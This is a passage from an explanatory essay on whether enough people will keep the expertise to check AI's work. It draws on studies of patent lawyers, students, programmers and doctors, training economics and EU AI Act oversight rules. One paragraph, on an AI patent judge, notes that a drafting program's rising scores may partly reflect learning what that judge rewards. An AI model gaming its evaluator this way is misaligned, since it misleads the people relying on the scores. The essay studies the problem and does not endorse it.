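Few gatekeepers catch that many liars. They can punish lying more harshly, but that also does more harm to people they wrongly accuse. The emoji experiment shows that even people who honestly report not using AI may be penalized. Counters who reported no AI use, truthfully or not, lost 11.5 percent of their bonuses on average, slightly more than the 9.7 percent lost by those the researchers had observed not using it. Counters who reported using it on every grid lost 32 percent.

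If the charity ignores AI and judges only the result, nobody has a reason to lie about using it, and Marta competes on equal terms. This rule works well for the volunteer's letter, which only has to be correct and do its job. It fails in the contest because Owen ties for first place by describing an eviction that never happened, and the judges can't tell from the page. It also invites many more entries like his, since each takes only a few minutes.

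The charity could do better by combining the rules, requiring entrants to declare AI use but keeping the declarations from the judges until they have scored the entries. Telling judges to ignore AI use probably wouldn't work, since Almog's freelancers penalised it even when doing so could cost them money. Before awarding the prize, the charity could phone the five best entrants and ask about their evictions. Marta could describe hers and send the landlord's notice, while Owen would have to make up more details. The calls would test whether the stories are true, which matters more to the charity than who translated them. The charity has time for five calls, but somebody would still have to read all the entries first.

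## Will enough people still be able to check AI's work?

If a lawyer checks the volunteer's letter before it goes out, the tenant is protected and the volunteer can still use a chatbot. But the lawyer can spot a bad letter because he wrote hundreds of his own before chatbots could write them. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts like him, and may not last once they retire. Most of them are still working, so there are probably enough to check AI's work for the next ten years or so. After that, it depends on whether beginners who use AI still become experts, and on how much of the checking AI can take over.

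### Drafting with AI and judging without it

The clearest evidence on beginners at work comes from patent lawyers. A patent application describes an invention, and its claims list what others may not copy. A single word can change how much the patent protects, and lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to choose the words well.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. The researchers gave 90 randomly chosen lawyers an AI writing assistant from Google, and the other 43 went without it until the study ended. After ten days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted part of an application from an inventor's notes. Everyone then corrected a badly flawed draft without AI. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

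The numbers of lawyers below come from *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper. The lead on the last task comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (AI group / others) | AI group's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | AI group | 70 / 35 | 0.34 |
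| Draft after 90 days | AI group | 67 / 31 | 0.38 |
| Correction after 90 days | Nobody | 62 / 29 | 0.32 |

A lead of 0.34 moves a lawyer up by about ten places in a group of 100. The correction task imitated an ordinary part of the job, in which lawyers search one another's drafts for "patent profanity", their term for words such as "must" and "essential" that needlessly narrow a patent. Because it tests checking, it is the part of the trial closest to what the lawyer does with the volunteer's letter.

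The whole lead on that test came from seniors, who had at least seven years' experience. Seniors who had worked with the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors had improved more than seniors while drafting with AI, but without it they did no better on average than juniors who had never had it. Their scores also varied more, with more strong and more weak results. Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

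One explanation, which the trial didn't test, is that a senior lawyer learns by comparing each suggestion with what she would have written, while a junior has nothing to compare it with. Three months of better drafts hadn't made the juniors better at judging a draft, but they did about as well as their colleagues without AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI held them back.

Even that is uncertain, because only 24 juniors did the correction task and only seven of those were in the group without AI. One unusually strong or weak lawyer among seven can change the average a lot, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The seniors' result is based on 67 people. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), the plan registered before the trial, allowed for up to 350 participants. About a third of the lawyers who took part never finished, and the dropout rate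 was similar in both groups.

Google built the assistant, paid for the study, employs six of its seven authors and is a client of the firms, which is a reason to be cautious about the favorable results. These ties matter less for the juniors' result, which won't help Google's sales.

### Asking for explanations or asking for answers

Experiments with students and programmers suggest why juniors might have diverged. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group had only their books and notes, another had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that was given hints by teachers and was meant to avoid giving away the answer.

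During practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48 percent more problems than those with books, and students with the tutor solved 127 percent more. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor prevented the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

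Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, found something similar among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant, and they finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work later.

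Programmers who let the assistant write the code generally scored below 40 percent. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it had written, scored 65 percent or more, about as well as people who worked without it.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other chatbot. On a test without AI, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent less time writing and more time reading, and they enjoyed the task more.

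Among students who used AI, about half used it mainly for explanations and a third mainly to do the writing. In the October version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have cared more about the subject. The Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided at random who got the tutor and who got the plain chatbot.

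The college students who gained most also tended to have better grades and test scores, which agrees with the patent trial. Both studies suggest that AI can widen the gap in what people learn even when it narrows the gap in what they produce.

In law, the stage at which students use AI may matter as well. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, helped run a randomised trial in which law students gathered legal materials, applied the rules to a problem and revised their analysis. Students who used AI early on did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. AI was less useful for revision. Midwest Frontier AI reports that it improved the weakest students' work but could make the strongest students' work worse. The material was new to everyone, so the trial provides little evidence about students working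 on material they have already studied.

Outside experiments, few people use AI as a tutor unless somebody arranges it. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128,569 conversations about coding and writing. Users developed, tested or revised an idea in only 4.9 percent of their messages. They did so more often when working on code, probably because people want to know why a program crashed but can still use a dull paragraph. The share was also higher in conversations where the chatbot explained or gave feedback instead of handing over the result. Many of these users didn't want to learn, and we can't tell from a message what its writer learned. Still, a junior who uses the chatbot as most people do will mostly be collecting answers.

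### Can experts lose what they have?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI for some patients but not others, depending on the date. Scientific American presents the study as a sign of how quickly AI can erode human abilities.

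In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent among patients they examined without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795). Busier doctors might miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also lower than before. This sort of software usually raises detection in trials, so the fall suggests that the doctors had less time or that the patients had fewer growths to find.

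If tiredness or different patients explained the whole change, though, the doctors' unaided rate shouldn't depend on how much they had used the software. Nobody has yet tested whether it does. Three months is also very little time for someone who has done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to flag something, a habit they could drop.

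Better evidence of a real loss of skill comes from an accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2023. For years its staff had relied on a program to do the accounts for clients' buildings and equipment. When the firm dropped the program, the staff discovered that they no longer knew how to do the work, and nobody had noticed the loss while the program was running.

Losing a skill can be harmless. Few people regret that accountants can't add long columns of figures in their heads, since calculators are reliable and everywhere. But the loss is a harm if the software may be unavailable, or if people need the skill to tell when the software is wrong, as they do when checking AI's work.

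### Who pays to train the next checker?

A firm that needs an expert can train one or hire one that someone else trained. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares the incentive to stop training to overgrazing on a shared pasture, an example the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit but shares the damage to the grass, so herders add too many. Likewise, a firm that stops training juniors keeps the savings but shares the loss of experts with every firm that hires from the same pool.

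Suppose ten law firms hire from one another. Training a junior costs a firm 50, and the expert she becomes is worth 120 over her career. She may move at any time, so each firm can expect a tenth of that value, or 12.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a junior | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the routine work she does meanwhile | 45 | 5 |
| What the training really costs her firm | 5 | 45 |
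| Her firm's expected share of her later value | 12 | 12 |
| **Her firm's gain or loss** | **+7** | **−33** |
| Gain or loss to all ten firms together | +115 | +75 |

Before AI, the firm trained her because it needed someone to do the routine work, and the profession got an expert almost as a by-product. Once AI does that work, the firm loses money by training her, even though the ten firms together would still gain 75. This can happen even if no firm is short-sighted, because a firm that trained her anyway would be paying to supply its competitors with an expert.

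The damage also appears late. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 40 retire each year, and a junior takes ten years to become an expert. If firms cut their hiring from 40 juniors a year to 20 in 2026, the number of experts stays at 1,000 until 2036, because the juniors they had already hired keep qualifying. It then falls by 20 a year. Even if firms notice straight away and go back to hiring 40, those juniors won't qualify until 2046, when only 800 experts are left.

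Lovett presents this as a prediction that could prove false, and says most professions have a healthy supply of experts today. The fall in first jobs in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with the prediction, but economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. Firms can also make training profitable by paying juniors less, which moves the cost onto people who may not be able to afford it, or by asking them to repay the cost if they leave early. If an expert tends to stay, her firm's share might be 60 instead of 12, and training would be profitable even with AI.

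He expects the problem to be worse in software, financial analysis and legal research than in medicine and engineering, partly because medicine and engineering have stricter requirements for supervised practice. Studies of prices and quality would miss this argument for licensing. If a licence requires supervised hours, somebody has to take on juniors, even if their work doesn't pay for itself. But the requirement doesn't guarantee that juniors learn if the software does the work.

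### The job of watching a machine

Long before chatbots, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem among people who supervise automatic equipment in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part. They then ask an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator's skill fades while she watches, and the machine is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when she needs that skill most.

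She also pointed out that the first operators of automatic equipment had learned to run it by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have. Over forty years later, Brookings makes much the same argument about AI.

As AI makes fewer mistakes, it becomes harder for the person checking it to stay alert. Suppose the lawyer checks 20 of the volunteer's letters a day and the chatbot makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 100. He comes across a mistake about once a week. If the chatbot improves to one in 1,000, he comes across one every ten weeks, and each letter in between gives him another reason to think he needn't look. Counsel from Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies develop AI, but if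 their counsel are right, the lawyers who check those drafts already face this difficulty.

People trust software too much, and experience only partly protects them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that seemed to come from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 percent of the time and very experienced ones 46 percent. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study were also experts. And according to a survey that Lovett cites, 60 percent of employees are confident enough in AI's output that they don't routinely check it.

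### A gate for checkers

Lawmakers increasingly rely on people to check what AI systems do and to correct or stop them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, so that people can understand the systems' limits, override them and switch them off. Those people are also meant to be aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the software. Under Article 26, an employer or school that uses such a system must have it overseen by people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". When police or others use software to identify people remotely from their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

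The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and member states have since backed new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exams, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't define competence. An employer could appoint a manager who has read thousands of job applications, or one who has taken a half-day course. Authority matters as much as competence, because a junior employee who spots a bad ranking can't do much about it if her boss wants the list quickly.

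Most of the barriers that writers, artists and licensing boards have built restrict who may produce work. A rule about who may oversee the work would let anyone draft a legal letter, including a volunteer, so long as somebody competent checks it before it goes out. The oversight rule shuts out far fewer people, and it also covers the lawyer who uses a chatbot carelessly, whom an ordinary licence doesn't stop. American patent practice already works partly like this. Under the patent office's 2024 guidance, practitioners who use AI still have to check the accuracy of what they submit, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

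But an oversight rule takes experts' time and depends on there always being experts. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that lawyers' rules on professional responsibility rest on the assumption that the profession will keep producing people who can exercise that responsibility. An oversight rule can also benefit insiders. If only a licensed lawyer may approve the volunteer's letters, lawyers are paid for every letter, whether or not they find any mistakes.

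Answering this question requires testing whether people who qualify as checkers notice more mistakes than people who don't. That can't be assumed, because in Ma and colleagues' study, experts in data science missed the circular error nearly as often as novices did. It is also unclear whether someone has to be able to do a job to check it. Lovett thinks people need deep knowledge, built up through practice, to spot a serious mistake in work that looks fine. Yet many good book editors have never written a novel. They learned by reading closely and being told when they were wrong, and juniors could perhaps learn to check AI's work the same way. The patent trial doesn't settle this, because its juniors practised drafting with AI, not correcting.

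### If AI does the checking

None of this would matter much if AI could check AI's work. Lovett accepts that if AI becomes reliable without supervision in important work, the problem will no longer be a shortage of experts but a lack of work for them.

Work with one right answer, such as a calculation, should be the easiest for AI to check. Suppose a physicist asks a model to repeat a calculation that took her a day. The model's solution differs from hers, and when she compares the two, she finds that she made the mistake.

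If this kept happening, she would do well to ask the model before a colleague. But she had to decide what to calculate before the model could check it, and then work out which solution was right. An expert can do that much faster than she can solve the problem herself, because she only has to look at the step where the two solutions differ. Someone who understands neither solution can only choose the source they trust more.

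AI can also help people check things that aren't calculations. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court may rule for the lender by default after reviewing the lender's documents. There is no opponent to point out mistakes, so it is up to the reviewer to catch them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a randomised trial, reviewers with an AI assistant worked faster and more accurately. The assistant highlighted and cited passages in the documents, so reviewers could look at the evidence instead of trusting the software. This result is compatible with the mammogram experiment, which shows what happens when people are given a wrong conclusion.

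AI judges aren't always dependable when a task has no single right answer. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an AI's grades for patent drafts with those of a professional patent attorney. The two ranked drafts similarly on some aspects of quality, though the AI's scores were consistently off, and agreed only weakly on others. When a drafting program revised its work using the AI judge's comments, its score kept rising over successive rounds. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but because the same judge gave both the comments and the scores, some may only come from the program learning what that judge scores highly.

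A second AI is also a weaker check when it can miss the same things as the first. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 letters and 20 contain a serious mistake. A checker that catches 90 percent of mistakes would miss 2 of them. But if 10 of the 20 letters are wrong because the volunteer left out the date on the tenancy agreement, a checker that sees only what she typed can't catch those. It would catch 9 of the other 10, so 11 bad letters would go out instead of 2.

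A lawyer who read only the letter would miss those as well. Catching them requires asking the tenant for the agreement, which a chatbot could also do if she let it question him. So fewer checks need people than professionals like to claim, and those checks change as the software improves. They currently include finding out facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the tenant is too frightened of his landlord to go to court, and deciding what the work is for. A patent lawyer can ask AI how likely a broad claim is to fail, but the client has to decide how much risk to take.

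A firm that uses one AI to approve another's work also needs evidence of how often both are wrong, and that evidence can't come only from the two AIs. Sometimes the results provide it. An advice office, for example, doesn't need an expert to count how many tenants got their deposits back. But faults in a bridge or a contract may take twenty years to appear, so the firm needs someone who can judge a sample of the work now. Even where a computer can verify every step, as with mathematical proofs written in a formal language, a person has to confirm that the theorem it verified is the one she meant.

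A profession could check AI's work with fewer experts than it has today if AI handles the ordinary checks. But those experts would have to be very good, because they would see only the cases the software couldn't settle, and they would have to become that good without the ordinary cases their predecessors learned on.

### Keeping people in practice

The guarded tutor in the Turkish schools is the best-tested way to protect learning while people use AI. It prevented the harm, and teachers only had to write the hints. But students who used it did no better than those with books, and a student can get around it by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window.

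Others require practice without AI. The Signal reports that New York City's public schools have barred pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI in the 2026–27 school year, with exceptions such as for disabled pupils. There are no results yet. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found that relying on the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover the aircraft quickly in an emergency. A hospital could have its doctors do one colonoscopy in five without AI, but if the software does find more growths, those patients would get worse care to make later patients safer. Simulators avoid that trade-off, and firms including KPMG and Deloitte have started to build simulated practice for juniors, though in September The Signal knew of no vendor that had shown that the skills carry over to real work.

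Juniors also need real work that is worth learning from. The open-source project that bans AI on its beginners' tasks gives up a little speed to keep such work for them, and it can do so because nobody pays for those tasks by the hour. A law firm's clients do pay by the hour, and they may refuse to pay for a junior to do slowly what a chatbot does in a minute.

That leaves the question of who pays for training. The American government gives hospitals billions of dollars a year to train junior doctors, mostly through its Medicare insurance programme. In effect the public pays because it benefits whichever hospital employs the doctor later. Britain makes large employers pay. Since 2017 they have owed a levy of 0.5 percent of their pay bill, which they can recover by training apprentices. In the example of the ten law firms, a levy like this would work if it brought the cost of training a junior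 below 12. But many British employers spent the money on courses for existing staff, including managers, and fewer people started apprenticeships than before. To produce new experts, a levy has to fund training only for new people.

Airports keep their screeners alert with a method that other professions could copy cheaply. Software inserts images of guns and knives into the X-rays of real bags, then immediately tells the screener whether she missed one. She gets practice spotting weapons, which she would otherwise almost never see, and her supervisor learns what share she catches. The tenants' advice office could do the same by slipping two bad letters a month into the pile that the lawyer checks. If he signed both, the office would know he had stopped reading closely.
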